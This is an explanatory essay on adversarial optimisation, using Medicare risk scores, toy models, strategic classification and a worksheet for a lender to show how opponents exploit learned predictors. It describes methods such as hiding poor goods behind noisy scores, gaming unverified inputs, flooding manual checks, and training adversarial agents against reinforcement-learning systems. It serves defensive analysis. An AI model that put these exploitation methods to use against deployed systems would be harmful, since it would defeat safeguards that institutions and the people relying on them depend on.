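# How an opponent exploits a learned predictor that misjudges the opponent's influence

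## What the failure is, with two small models

Insurers, banks, public agencies and game-playing programs all act on learned predictors, which are models that estimate from past data what a patient will cost, whether a payment is fraudulent or which move wins. Designers usually test a predictor on past cases that nobody picked to make it fail. Once it is in use, other people influence which cases reach it and what those cases look like, and some of them gain when it errs. Adversarial optimisation is the failure that occurs when one of them understands the predictor well enough to pick the cases it gets wrong. The term comes from *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018), a paper on how several learning systems, or the people behind them, can spoil one another's results.

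The US Medicare programme gives a large example. Medicare insures older and disabled Americans, and in 2025 some 55 per cent of those eligible got their cover from a private plan. Medicare pays the plan a set amount per member, which rises with the member's risk score, a prediction of that person's medical spending that rests largely on recorded diagnoses. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the yearly status report of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, these members will cost $76 billion more in 2026 than the same people would have cost in the traditional programme, where Medicare pays doctors and hospitals directly. The commission attributes $57 billion to "favorable selection": people whose risk scores overpredict their spending join private plans more often than people whose scores underpredict it. Another $22 billion comes from coding intensity,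 the tendency for private plans to record more diagnoses for the same person, which pushes the score up. (The two add up to more than the total because, without them, the plans would have cost Medicare about $3 billion less than the traditional programme.)

This can happen without anyone intending it. Some people use less care than their health would suggest, and doctors in the traditional programme may leave diagnoses out. MedPAC also lists fraudulent diagnoses and benefit designs that put off people whose costs the score underpredicts, and it says that the available data often cannot separate the causes. Differences between insurers suggest that choice may play some part. In 2024, eight organisations coded more than 20 per cent above the level in traditional Medicare, while 16 per cent of members were in plans that coded below the level for which Medicare already corrects.

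The size of the coding effect is disputed. An analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare puts the coding difference at 1.5 to 2 per cent, according to *MedPAC - with a grain of salt* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which argues the private plans' side. MedPAC projects a difference for 2026 of about 10 per cent before the standard correction and 4 per cent after it. USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* supports MedPAC's account of the two causes and describes the campaign against the commission's findings as advocacy.

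### The definition and its origin

Adversarial optimisation, the third of five failure modes Manheim lists, can occur when the victim's model leaves out some of the ways an opponent can affect the system. An opponent that understands how the victim decides can then pick cases that the model gets wrong, that serve the opponent's own goal, or both.

In this definition, the victim has a goal, which is what it wants, and a metric, which it measures and optimises as a stand-in for that goal. Medicare wants to pay what a member's care should cost, and it pays on the risk score. The opponent has a different goal and some model of how the victim decides, which can be as crude as knowing which diagnoses raise the payment. The victim's designers did not account for the opponent's influence channel, which is its way of changing or choosing the cases. A private plan has some influence over who enrols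 and what goes into the medical record, and a formula that treats both as facts about the patient leaves out that influence.

Manheim gives a cleaner example from electricity. Some power markets set output and prices with an optimisation program whose criteria everyone knows. A company that owns plants or power lines can time its maintenance so that the program sets prices that suit it. He cites Enron's manipulation of the Californian market as an instance. As he describes it, the company doesn't need to break in or make a false report.

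The idea is older than its name. Goodhart's law, based on a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split the law into four mechanisms. In one of them, adversarial Goodhart, optimising a proxy gives everyone with a different goal a reason to tie that goal to the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, made the order of moves explicit. The agent selects first, knowing that a regulator will later select on the metric. Manheim extended this from regulators to any two parties, and his draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, still calls the failure "adversarial misalignment".

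An opponent can exploit two of the other mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score selects partly for luck, since a very high score usually contains some favourable error. In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores can come from unusual conditions where the relation between score and goal seen in ordinary data no longer holds. Both occur without an opponent, but an opponent deliberately makes them worse. Extreme scores are a good target because, as Garrabrant points out, it is easier to manipulate a few cases with extreme scores than to manipulate all cases.

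*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and, with less conviction, that it doesn't fit with the other categories, because its definition refers to agents and theirs are statistical. From a statistical standpoint, both points are fair, since the errors are the same whether or not an agent exploits them. The agent still matters, though, to someone defending a predictor. Past data can reveal how often chance inputs hit a weak spot, but an opponent can search for one and wait to exploit it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that adversaries will not want to start manipulating until testing is over, so a clean test record is weak evidence about this particular failure.

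### First model: hiding bad goods behind noise

In the first of Manheim's two toy models (3.1), every option has a true value x. The victim wants high x but sees only a score X. The score is normally distributed around x, so it is right on average, and its variance σ²(y) depends on a second quantity y. The opponent knows both X and y and wants the victim to end up with low x. The model's title, "Adversarial Goal Poisoning", is confusing because nobody tampers with training data. Manheim also writes that the opponent picks cases with large y and small X, but he presumably means small x, the true value, because the victim chooses options with high X.

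Suppose ten honest goods are on offer, each worth 5, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top honest score averages about 6.5. The opponent offers ten goods worth only 2 each, of a kind whose scores have a standard deviation of 5. Their top score averages 2 + 5 × 1.54, or about 9.7. A victim that takes the highest score buys one of the opponent's goods about 86 per cent of the time, and gets an average value of about 2.4 instead of 5.

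An auditor who checked the opponent's scores would find no bias in them: over all ten goods they average 2, which is correct. The damage comes from taking the maximum. Some of it would be there without any opponent, as Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show with a simulation in which a decision maker picks the highest of three noisy estimates. When all three options are equally good, the winning estimate overshoots by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With the true values one standard deviation apart, the overshoot is still 0.54, and the choice is right 73 per cent of the time. (Their original paper had 0.22 for that overshoot, because of an error in the simulation.)

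Garrabrant observes that a victim facing only the regressional effect should still choose the option with the highest score. The result will tend to fall short of that score, but no other option is a better bet. This advice works when all the scores are about equally noisy. Here the opponent has made the scores on its side of the market noisier, so a high score there carries much less information than a high score from the honest side.

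A victim that knew this could correct for it. Suppose it believes, before seeing any score, that goods of this sort are worth 4 on average, with a variance of 1, and suppose it knows the variance σ² of each score. The best estimate of a good's value after a score s is then

4 + (s − 4) / (1 + σ²).

The victim keeps half of the distance between the score and 4 for an honest good, and one twenty-sixth of it for one of the opponent's goods.

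| | Honest goods | Opponent's goods |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 5 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 1 | 5 |
| Expected top score out of ten | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| The same, corrected with the right variances | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| The same, corrected as if every standard deviation were 1 | 5.3 | 6.8 |

With the right variances, the victim picks an honest good almost every time. In the last row, the victim makes the same correction but assumes that all scores are equally noisy, and it still prefers the opponent's best good, 6.8 to 5.3. So the victim needs to know y for the correction to work, and y is the one thing it is assumed not to know in this model.

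Even after the successful correction, the victim values the opponent's good at 4.2, more than twice its worth, because a score with that much noise carries almost no information and the victim falls back on its prior belief. An opponent can therefore pass off poor goods as roughly average ones. That gains it no sales in this market, but it would if the honest goods were worth 2.5, since their best corrected score would then be about 4.0. More generally, Demski and Garrabrant state that a Bayesian estimate removes the predictable disappointment, but that it often takes too much computation and can be trusted only if the prior covers the truth. A prior that leaves out an opponent who chooses the noise does not meet that condition.

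### Second model: borrowing the victim's own selection

Manheim and Garrabrant call the second model Campbell's law, after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim took it over almost unchanged as Model 3.2, "Adversarial Optimization Theft". The victim's metric is its goal plus something irrelevant, and the opponent's metric is its own goal multiplied by that same irrelevant thing:

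M_V = G_V + X

M_O = G_O × X

The opponent learns the victim's metric, M_V, and then chooses its own metric, M_O. It selects states of the world with high M_O, and the victim then uses M_V to select among the states that remain.

Selecting on the product M_O helps the opponent because the victim tends to remove the high-M_O states that the opponent doesn't want. M_O is high when G_O and X are both large and positive, and also when both are large and negative. The opponent's goal does badly in the second group, but the victim selects for high G_V + X and so tends to reject states with negative X.

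Let G_V, G_O and X be independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Over all states, the correlation between the opponent's goal G_O and its metric M_O is 0. In the top 10 per cent of states by M_V, it is about 0.85. The victim's ranking does not depend on G_O, so within that group G_O is still standard normal and independent of X, and the correlation equals the mean of X divided by the square root of the mean of X². The mean of X there is about 1.24, and the mean of X² is about 2.12.

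In a simple version of its move, the opponent discards the half of all states in which G_O and X have opposite signs. This alone gains it nothing, because G_O is still negative as often as positive in the remaining states. The victim then takes its top tenth. About 95 per cent of those states have positive X, and hence positive G_O, so the opponent's goal now averages about 0.72 standard deviations above zero. The victim's own goal averages 1.24, exactly as it would have without the opponent. Manheim calls the opponent's choice of metric "purely parasitic", which fits. The "and/or" in the definition covers this case. A victim that looks only at its own results will notice nothing, and whether it has lost anything depends on whether it would have wanted to avoid G_O, had anyone thought to write that into its goal.

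Both papers state the zero correlation too generally, for X normal with any mean μ. With X and G_O independent, the covariance of G_O and G_O × X is the mean of X times the variance of G_O, so it is zero only if X has mean zero or G_O never varies. If X had mean 1 and variance 1, and G_O were standard normal, the correlation over all states would be 0.71 before any selection. The mechanism still works despite this error, but the mean of X affects how easily the opponent can be detected. When the mean is zero, the correlation between the opponent's metric and the opponent's interests can be found only among the cases that the victim chose. When the mean is well away from zero, it can also be found in the whole population of cases.

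### Selecting cases and constructing them

In both models the opponent selects among existing states and doesn't create new ones. Favourable selection in Medicare also works this way, because it changes who enrols, while each member's record can still be perfectly accurate. Another of Manheim's examples of selection is a chess program that chooses the openings in which its rival is weakest. Coding intensity is different because it changes a given person's record. An opponent that constructs cases alters an input, or makes a new one, so that the predictor gets it wrong. For example, attacks on strong Go programs steer play into positions the programs misjudge.

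In a footnote to the Campbell's law model, Manheim and Garrabrant remark that agents could alter the causal structure instead of selecting, but doubt that the difference is critical to the dynamics. They are probably right about the algebra, but the difference matters in practice to a defender. A selected case is genuine, so no check on the truth of the input will catch it, and only the mix of cases looks odd. A constructed case may contain something false or physically strange that a check can find. The opponent can also select only from cases that exist, but can construct any case that is feasible with the resources available.

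Security taxonomies mostly cover construction. NIST (2025), the US standards institute's classification of attacks on machine learning, defines evasion as modifying inputs so that the prediction changes to one the attacker chooses. Evasion is its main category for attacks on the outputs of a finished predictor. An insurer who attracts the right members doesn't modify any inputs, so an organisation could check for evasion, find none, and still be paying for favourable selection.

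### What falls outside the definition

Poisoning changes what the predictor learns. NIST places it in the training stage, where the attacker inserts or alters training examples. Manheim treats it under his fourth mode, input spoofing and filtering, in which an opponent adds false evidence to the victim's training data or keeps true evidence out. Adversarial optimisation can instead leave the predictor unchanged and exploit the errors it already has.

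This distinction is less clear in practice. Manheim classifies it as adversarial optimisation when traders move a price with real trades to lure others into following, and as spoofing when traders post orders and quickly cancel them, because those orders are false evidence. But a trading program may react to a false order immediately without learning anything from it. And if a predictor keeps updating while it is in use, the same input can exploit it now and also corrupt its later predictions.

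Hacking, which Manheim calls goal co-option and lists as his fifth mode, requires control over the system that the victim runs or relies on. The opponent rewrites the reward function, intercepts the output or changes stored labels. NIST likewise leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Access to the system can still help with adversarial optimisation, because an intruder who only reads may learn enough to choose cases well. An outsider who copies the model by querying it may also learn enough. Manheim put the Campbell's law model under goal co-option in an earlier draft but moved it to adversarial optimisation in the finished paper. It fits better there because the opponent in that model never touches the victim's system.

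Accidental shift involves no opponent. Data can drift, or several parties can unintentionally push a system into a region where the predictor fails, which Manheim calls accidental steering, the first of his modes. He mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars, though neither was exploiting the other. The two kinds of failure differ after the victim fixes a weak spot, because an opponent tends to move towards the next one and accidental drift does not. Both are probably happening in Medicare. The payment error is the same size whatever the cause, but the cause matters for predicting what the plans will do after the next change to the formula.

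### Why some gap always remains

Manheim argues that even a careful designer could not list and close every influence channel. Machine learning succeeds because it can approximate a relation without inspecting every possible state, and every such approximation simplifies. He infers from a control theory result by Conant and Ashby that any attempt to control a system more complex than one's model of it will be imperfect. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of its environment is smaller than the environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole.

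Other parties make the shortfall worse, and Manheim uses poker to show by how much. Two-player Texas Hold'em without betting has about 2.8 × 10^12 possible situations. Allowing even a reduced form of betting raises the figure to around 10^18, and each player must then read the other's bets as evidence about hidden cards while allowing for bluffs. Designers commonly avoid this work by treating what others do as noise or by assuming that no adversary exists, which are the omissions the definition describes.

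The argument convincingly shows that gaps exist, but it doesn't establish how large they are. An error can be tiny, or sit where no opponent can reach it, or take more effort to exploit than it is worth. In some settings a victim doesn't need a model of its opponent at all. No opponent, however well informed, can on average beat a rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random with probability one third. Manheim cites work that describes two-player limit hold'em as essentially solved, which means that a program can play it so well that even a perfect opponent gains almost nothing. These are small, closed games with fixed rules, and Medicare is neither small nor closed, but they show that a victim with an incomplete model won't necessarily lose.

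In his paper, Manheim called the failures unavoidable in some senses, but concluded that they were "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". These claims are consistent if the first is about gaps in general and the second is about any particular gap that someone has found. He also judged the failures seen by then to be minimally disruptive and expected worse ones as systems grew more complex. The simplification argument cannot support that forecast by itself. How much a given predictor could lose is an empirical question that depends on which channels its opponents actually have.

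## Listing the ways an opponent can influence the inputs

A victim can find the channels open to its opponents by going through the predictor's inputs one at a time. For each input, the victim lists who can affect it, how, how much money or effort that takes, and what they would gain. Beside this, the victim notes what the designers assumed about the input when they built the predictor. Trouble is likely wherever the assumptions disagree with the list, as they do for the diagnoses that Medicare's private plans record.

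Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, puts this comparison into mathematical form. It studies classifiers whose subjects change their features, at some cost, to get a better decision. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, trace it to two earlier papers. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) showed how to compute the victim's best rule by including the subjects' responses in the function the victim minimises. Hardt and colleagues (2016) gave an efficient algorithm for certain kinds of cost and proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it in reasonable time.

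### How the subject and the victim choose

The victim moves first and commits to a classifier f, which accepts or rejects. A subject with features x sees f and then picks the features x′ that leave it best off:

x_f = the x′ that maximises u · 1[f accepts x′] − c(x, x′)

Here u is what acceptance is worth to the subject, 1[…] equals 1 if f accepts x′ and 0 if it doesn't, and c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from x to x′. A subject that f already accepts stays where it is. So does a subject for whom every acceptable x′ costs more than u. The victim sees only x_f, so it should choose f to minimise

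P( f(x_f) ≠ y )

where y is the subject's true label, qualified or unqualified. Ordinary training minimises P( f(x) ≠ y ), which comes to the same thing only if nobody moves. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, because one player commits and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The subject's choice is its best response. The model also assumes that moving leaves y unchanged. A student who prepares for a test and learns the subject has changed y, and the victim should be glad of it.

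Suppose a lender's applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those at 0.5 or above are qualified. If the scores are honest, a cut-off of 0.5 produces no mistakes. Now suppose acceptance is worth 1 to every applicant, and raising a score costs 10 per point. A rise of 0.1 costs 1, the full value of acceptance, so no applicant will raise a score by more than 0.1, which is the applicants' reach. If the lender ignores this and keeps the cut-off at 0.5, everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 moves up to 0.5, and the lender wrongly accepts 10 per cent of all applicants.

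With a cut-off of 0.6, every decision is right again, because only applicants who start at 0.5 or above can reach it. But the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6, a fifth of all the qualified, now have to spend something to pass, on average half of what acceptance is worth to them. The lender's error rate doesn't include this spending. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the same work, has an optional term for it in the victim's objective. A firm that cares only about its own profit may well leave the term out, but a public agency should probably include it.

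Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) point out in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* that manipulation adds to the victim's errors only when the subject is unqualified. A qualified applicant who games the score still gets the right decision. The 0.6 cut-off is accurate only if the qualified applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 game the score. If none of them did, the lender would wrongly reject 10 per cent of all applicants.

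Hutton and colleagues use a manipulation graph to describe what people can do. Each point is a possible set of features, and a link from x to x′ means that a subject at x can get to x′. For many inputs this is more natural than a distance, and it suits cases where a specialist can list the moves, such as opening or closing a credit card before applying for a loan. The victim has a reason to remove moves where it can, because in the worst case and over a long enough run, the number of mistakes a learner must make grows with the largest number of moves open to any one subject. A learner that doesn't know the graph at all can do worse. Hutton and colleagues cite a proof by Shao and colleagues (2023) that its mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules it is choosing among.

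### A wrong estimate and a missing channel

Suppose the lender knows that applicants can raise their scores but misjudges their reach, the most they can raise them. If the lender assumes a reach of 0.1 and sets the cut-off at 0.6, but the true reach is 0.2, everyone from 0.4 upwards gets in, and the lender again wrongly accepts 10 per cent of applicants. If it assumes a reach of 0.2 and sets the cut-off at 0.7, but the true reach is 0.1, it wrongly rejects the 10 per cent between 0.5 and 0.6. In this example the error rate equals the size of the mistake about the reach, so a more accurate estimate always lowers it.

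Suppose the form also has a box for applicants referred by a partner firm. Nearly all past referrals repaid, so the trained predictor accepts anyone who ticks the box. Nobody checks the answer, and ticking the box takes no effort. Once applicants realise this, all the unqualified ones, who make up 50 per cent of applicants, get in. No cut-off on the score helps, and neither would a perfect estimate of the reach. The lender first has to notice that the box is a channel of influence, and then verify the answer or stop using the box.

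The mathematics of costs shows why a free feature is a special case. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, work out how far a subject can push its total under a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight β, adds up the results and accepts if the sum is high enough. In a simple case, where changing the features by d₁, d₂ and so on costs √(σ₁d₁² + σ₂d₂² + …), the largest gain worth paying for is

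u × √(β₁²/σ₁ + β₂²/σ₂ + …)

The lender's score has β = 1 and σ = 100, which gives 0.1, as before. As σ for any feature falls towards zero, that feature's term grows without limit unless its weight is zero. The theory assumes that every σ is positive, so it doesn't cover the referral box, where σ is zero. The victim must first find such features and remove them from the rule.

Many organisations follow a cruder rule and keep only the features they think are stable. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats every feature as either impossible to manipulate or completely open to manipulation, when people can change most behaviours with some effort or expense. Their objection is fair for the score, because dropping it would leave the lender with nothing to go on, but the crude rule gives the right answer for the referral box.

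### When the victim doesn't know the costs

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider a victim that must choose one rule and get it right the first time, as a financial regulator may have to. It can't try rules out and watch how people respond. They prove that for any two different cost functions of the kind above there is a population in which some rule is perfect under each cost, but any rule that is perfect under one of them does badly under the other. The two error rates add up to 1, so at best both are a half. (In the printed theorem the second cost appears where the first should be, which must be a slip.)

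The lender's example shows how this can happen. Suppose now that half of the applicants score 0.45 and the other half 0.55. Any cut-off that separates the two groups perfectly when the reach is 0.1 accepts everyone when it is 0.2, and any cut-off that is perfect for a reach of 0.2 rejects everyone when it is 0.1. Either way, half of the decisions are wrong. When the scores were evenly spread, the same mistake made only 10 per cent of the decisions wrong, because few applicants were close enough to the line for it to matter.

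That population is a worst case, so the paper also covers a milder one, in which the qualified and the unqualified each follow a normal distribution. Suppose the two groups are far enough apart that the best rule is right 99.9 per cent of the time. By the paper's formula, if the victim's estimate of how far people will move is off by one standard deviation, its error rate rises by about 1 percentage point. The rise is about 23 points at three standard deviations and almost 50 at six.

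An error of a given size in the estimated cost does the most damage when the feature is cheap, because the reach depends on the inverse of the cost. If the lender thinks a point costs 10 when it costs 5, its estimate of the reach is off by 0.1. The same overestimate on a point that costs 100 puts the reach off by less than 0.0005. A victim with limited time should therefore measure the costs of its cheapest channels first.

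Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that assuming manipulation is easier than it is can also fail, because the resulting strict rule turns away qualified people who can't meet it, as the 0.7 cut-off did. They recommend that the victim list plausible levels of difficulty and choose the rule whose worst result across all of them is least bad. If the lender believes only that the reach is between 0.1 and 0.2, it should set the cut-off at 0.65. It will then make at most 5 per cent of its decisions wrongly, whichever value in that range is true, compared with up to 10 per cent for a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7.

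The paper gives algorithms that find such a rule efficiently for linear classifiers. A wider set can raise the worst-case error, so the set should be no wider than necessary. For the lender, the worst-case error is half the width of the range, so a lender that allows for any reach between 0 and 0.4 must accept a possible error of 20 per cent. The guarantee covers only the costs in the set, so a range for the score does not protect the lender against manipulation of the referral box.

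### Costs that change and people who misjudge them

The rule itself can make a correct estimate of costs go out of date. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the following years, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. Similarly, if the lender's 0.6 cut-off brings coaching firms into the market and they halve the cost of a point, next year's reach is 0.2 and the 10 per cent error returns.

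The model has two stages. The victim knows today's costs and picks a rule, which determines a set of costs that might hold tomorrow. In simulations, partly built on real data about college admissions, a victim that allowed for this effect had somewhat worse results in the first stage but lower losses overall. Unexpectedly, part of the gain came from the first rule changing tomorrow's costs in a way that made gaming harder. These results are promising, but the model assumes that the victim knows the first stage's costs exactly and learns the second stage's before choosing its second rule, while a real lender would be unsure of both.

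The best-response formula also assumes that subjects calculate correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often don't. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains, compare results with what they expected and exaggerate small chances. If applicants feel every cost as twice its size, their effective reach is 0.05. The cut-off of 0.6 then turns away everyone between 0.5 and 0.55, or 5 per cent of all applicants. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence, since the victim guards against manipulation that doesn't occur.

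The opposite failure, under-defence, occurs when people manipulate more than a rational subject would. Lv and colleagues describe this as overshooting, but overshooting alone does no harm with a fixed cut-off, because a score of 0.65 passes just as 0.6 does. The harm comes from people who put more effort into manipulation than acceptance is worth. If excitement about the loan extends their reach to 0.15, the lender wrongly accepts the 5 per cent between 0.45 and 0.5. Lv and colleagues build the three biases into the subject's choice and report good results on synthetic and real data sets. The list's cost column should therefore record what people actually do, which may differ from what would benefit them.

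### Measuring costs in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in and around Nairobi. Some apps in Kenya grant small loans based on how people use their phones. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded participants' phone use and extracted more than 1,000 features, such as the number of calls made and texts received. Regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so the app instead paid people according to predictions about them.

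In some weeks participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, which gave a baseline. In other weeks the app offered a random payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, up to a limit. The researchers had already held focus groups on the best ways to manipulate each feature, and they discussed these methods with every participant to imitate what borrowers would discover over time. Paying one US cent per text raised the number of texts by about 25 a week, while paying the same amount per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

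They estimated costs from these responses. In their model, changing a behaviour by d actions costs ½αd², so if a rule pays b cents per action, a person will take b/α more actions. They put α at 0.591 for outgoing calls and 0.035 for outgoing texts, which makes texts about 17 times easier to manipulate. Gaming was also 2.5 times easier for the person at the 90th percentile of ability than for the person at the 10th.

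Such differences matter more than the average level of gaming. If half of the lender's applicants have a reach of 0.1 and the other half 0.2, the best possible cut-off still gets 5 per cent of decisions wrong, because no single cut-off suits both groups. Differences can also help the predictor. If qualified people find a feature easier to change than unqualified people do, the manipulation is evidence of quality, and Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that it can improve the predictions. The list is therefore more useful if it records who finds each channel easy to use.

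The last phase tested whole rules. The app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants it classified as high earners, and other weeks had other targets, such as intelligence or overall phone activity. The researchers compared a standard rule, fitted with LASSO (a regression method that drops weak features), with a robust rule that allowed for the measured costs. Each rule used up to three features, and the researchers randomly chose which participants could see it. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. Based on the cost estimates, this should make people send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted 0.107 cents per text, which should make them send about 3 fewer.

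These are the typical errors (root mean squared, in dollars a week) from the 2020 version, averaged over the three targets:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline weeks, no reason to game | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Forecast for when participants see the rule | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Actual, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Actual, rule shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The robust rule is slightly less accurate than the standard rule when nobody games it, but has a larger advantage when people do. In their 2025 revision, Björkegren and colleagues estimate that showing people the rule reduced performance by 23 per cent for the standard rule (standard error 5.9 points) and 9.3 per cent for the robust rule (4.2 points). Allowing for the costs of gaming therefore removed 59 per cent of the loss (standard error 18.7 points), though the true share could be from about a fifth to nearly all.

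The experiment is good evidence that measuring costs helps, and its authors know of no earlier test of such a rule on real people with money at stake. It is weaker evidence about lending. The phone features explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income and in intelligence, and a typical error was larger than the average payment. Both rules also did worse in use than was forecast from the measured costs. Some of that gap may be noise, since each figure in the bottom row is based on fewer than 260 person-weeks, but people may also have found ways to respond that the cost model left out.

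A rough estimate of costs can be far better than none, though much worse than a correct one. In a simulation from the 2020 paper, a standard rule had a squared error of 3,961 once people gamed it, while a robust rule with the true costs had an error of 1.9. When the victim assumed costs were twice their real size and ignored how behaviours affect one another, the error was 10.8. The researchers picked this case to show standard methods failing, so the gap shouldn't be taken as typical. Still, it is a useful counterweight to the worst-case theorem, in which a slightly wrong estimate can be no better than guessing.

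Few organisations could run the Kenyan experiment on their own customers, but asking people to predict the results may be an acceptable substitute. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics, local research staff and online workers in the United States, how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs but were too low overall. Such a survey is therefore better for ranking channels than for setting a cut-off, since a lender that used the answers uncorrected would be too strict.

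### Channels that bypass the subject

In every example so far, the person the victim judges is also the one who manipulates, but a list of the ways to influence the inputs should include other parties too. Suppose a broker earns a commission on every accepted applicant and recruits people who score just under 0.5. Of every 100 ordinary applicants, 10 score between 0.4 and 0.5. If the broker adds 10 more in that range and the lender still uses a cut-off of 0.5, wrong acceptances rise from 10 in 100 applicants to 20 in 110, or 18 per cent. This is the selection channel seen in Medicare. Recruiting these applicants would have no effect with a cut-off of 0.6 and a true reach of 0.1, because the lender would not wrongly accept any of them.

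*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests influence through bystanders. The victims were programs trained to win battles in the strategy game StarCraft II or to drive in a traffic simulator. The opponent controlled agents that took no part in the victims' task and could act only through the shared environment. It could not control the simulator or the victims, and it had no access to the victims' rewards. The researchers trained the opponent's agents to harm or delay the victims, using an estimate of progress based on what those agents could see.

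The victims' winning rate reportedly fell by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft maps, by 80 per cent on a simulated motorway and by 40 per cent at an intersection. In a comparison of training methods, the average fall on two of the same maps was 80 per cent, so the highest figures may reflect favourable settings. On one map, the faster of the two methods needed about 2 million practice games. An opponent could hardly play that many unnoticed against a system in use, though it might manage in a good simulator. Given this result, designers should list any party that shares an environment with the victim, even if it takes no part in the task.

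An opponent can also influence what the victim is able to do with its prediction. In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the opponent removes some of the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses, always leaving at least one. Most of the tests used small poker games, with victims trained through self-play. In the largest game, the victim lost an average of 0.09 per hand with all its moves available, 0.63 when moves were removed at random, and 3.00 when a trained opponent chose which to remove. The trained opponent's larger effect could come partly from removing moves more often, so Kujur also compared the two methods in a smaller game with equal numbers of affected decisions. The trained opponent still did more than twice as much damage as random removal (2.32 against 1.03).

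In a grid game where the victim must reach a goal past a pursuer, permanently disabling the "up" move did no harm because the victim found another route. Removing the move that mattered at each position lowered the victim's average result from +0.70 to −0.58. The effect was slight in a resource-collecting grid game, where few positions mattered much more than others. In poker, a victim whose moves stayed restricted did not recover with further training.

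Kujur's opponent is very strong because it can see the victim's private cards and controls the layer through which the victim acts. These powers come close to hacking as Manheim defines it. But even with only public information, the opponent did more harm than random removal of options (a loss of 1.71 per hand against 0.98). Options can also disappear without hacking, for instance when a supplier withdraws a service or a regulator forbids a practice.

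The lender could also lose an option like this. Suppose it keeps the cut-off at 0.5 and sends every score between 0.5 and 0.6 to a staff member who can find the true score. With a reach of 0.1, every gamed score falls in that band, so no unqualified applicant gets in and no qualified applicant has to pay. If someone submits so many applications that the lender accepts the backlog unchecked, the 10 per cent of applicants with true scores between 0.4 and 0.5 get in again. This happens without any change to the predictor or its inputs, because the lender wrongly assumed that staff could check every score in the band.

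### A worksheet for the lender

Each row below starts from the basic case, with evenly spread scores, and changes one thing.

| Channel | Who can use it, and how | Cost and gain | What the lender assumes | Result if the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Applicants, by retaking the test | 10 per point; acceptance is worth 1 | Nobody moves; cut-off 0.5 | 10% wrongly accepted |
| Score, a year later | Applicants, with cheaper coaching | 5 per point; acceptance is worth 1 | Reach is still 0.1; cut-off 0.6 | 10% wrongly accepted |
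| Referral box | Applicants, by ticking it | Free; acceptance is worth 1 | The answer is true | 50% wrongly accepted |
| Who applies | Brokers, by recruiting just below the line | Cost of recruiting; a commission | Scores stay evenly spread; cut-off 0.5 | 18% wrongly accepted, up from 10% |
| Manual check | Anyone able to flood the desk | Cost of the extra applications; entry without a check | Staff can check every doubtful score | 10% wrongly accepted |

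The lender should deal with the referral box first, because it causes the most damage and applicants can use it without giving anything up. The lender should also record a range for the score's reach and a date by which to measure it again. The "who" column should note what each party knows, since a free channel is harmless until somebody discovers it. Whether to publish the rule depends partly on how many free channels are left.

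## Working out what an opponent can learn about the predictor

How soon applicants discover the lender's referral box depends on what outsiders can learn about the predictor, which is often a lot. Many predictors stay the same for months, and every decision reveals something about them. The victim's interests are rarely secret either, since everyone knows that a lender wants its loans repaid. The victim knows much less about its opponents. It may not know who they are, what they gain from a wrong decision or which channels they can use. *VISER* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) models this imbalance as a game in which the opponent knows both players' payoffs and the victim knows only its own.

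### Levels of access

| Access | How an opponent might get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer publishes the model, or an insider leaks it | Calculating how any change to an input would change the output, and seeing the model's internal state |
| Gray-box queries | The opponent can run a copy, or pay for answers over the internet | Trying out cases before using one |
| Observed behaviour only | The opponent collects past decisions, logs or recordings | Building a rough model of the victim |
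| A similar public model | Somebody else has published a model for the same task | Looking for weaknesses that the victim may share |

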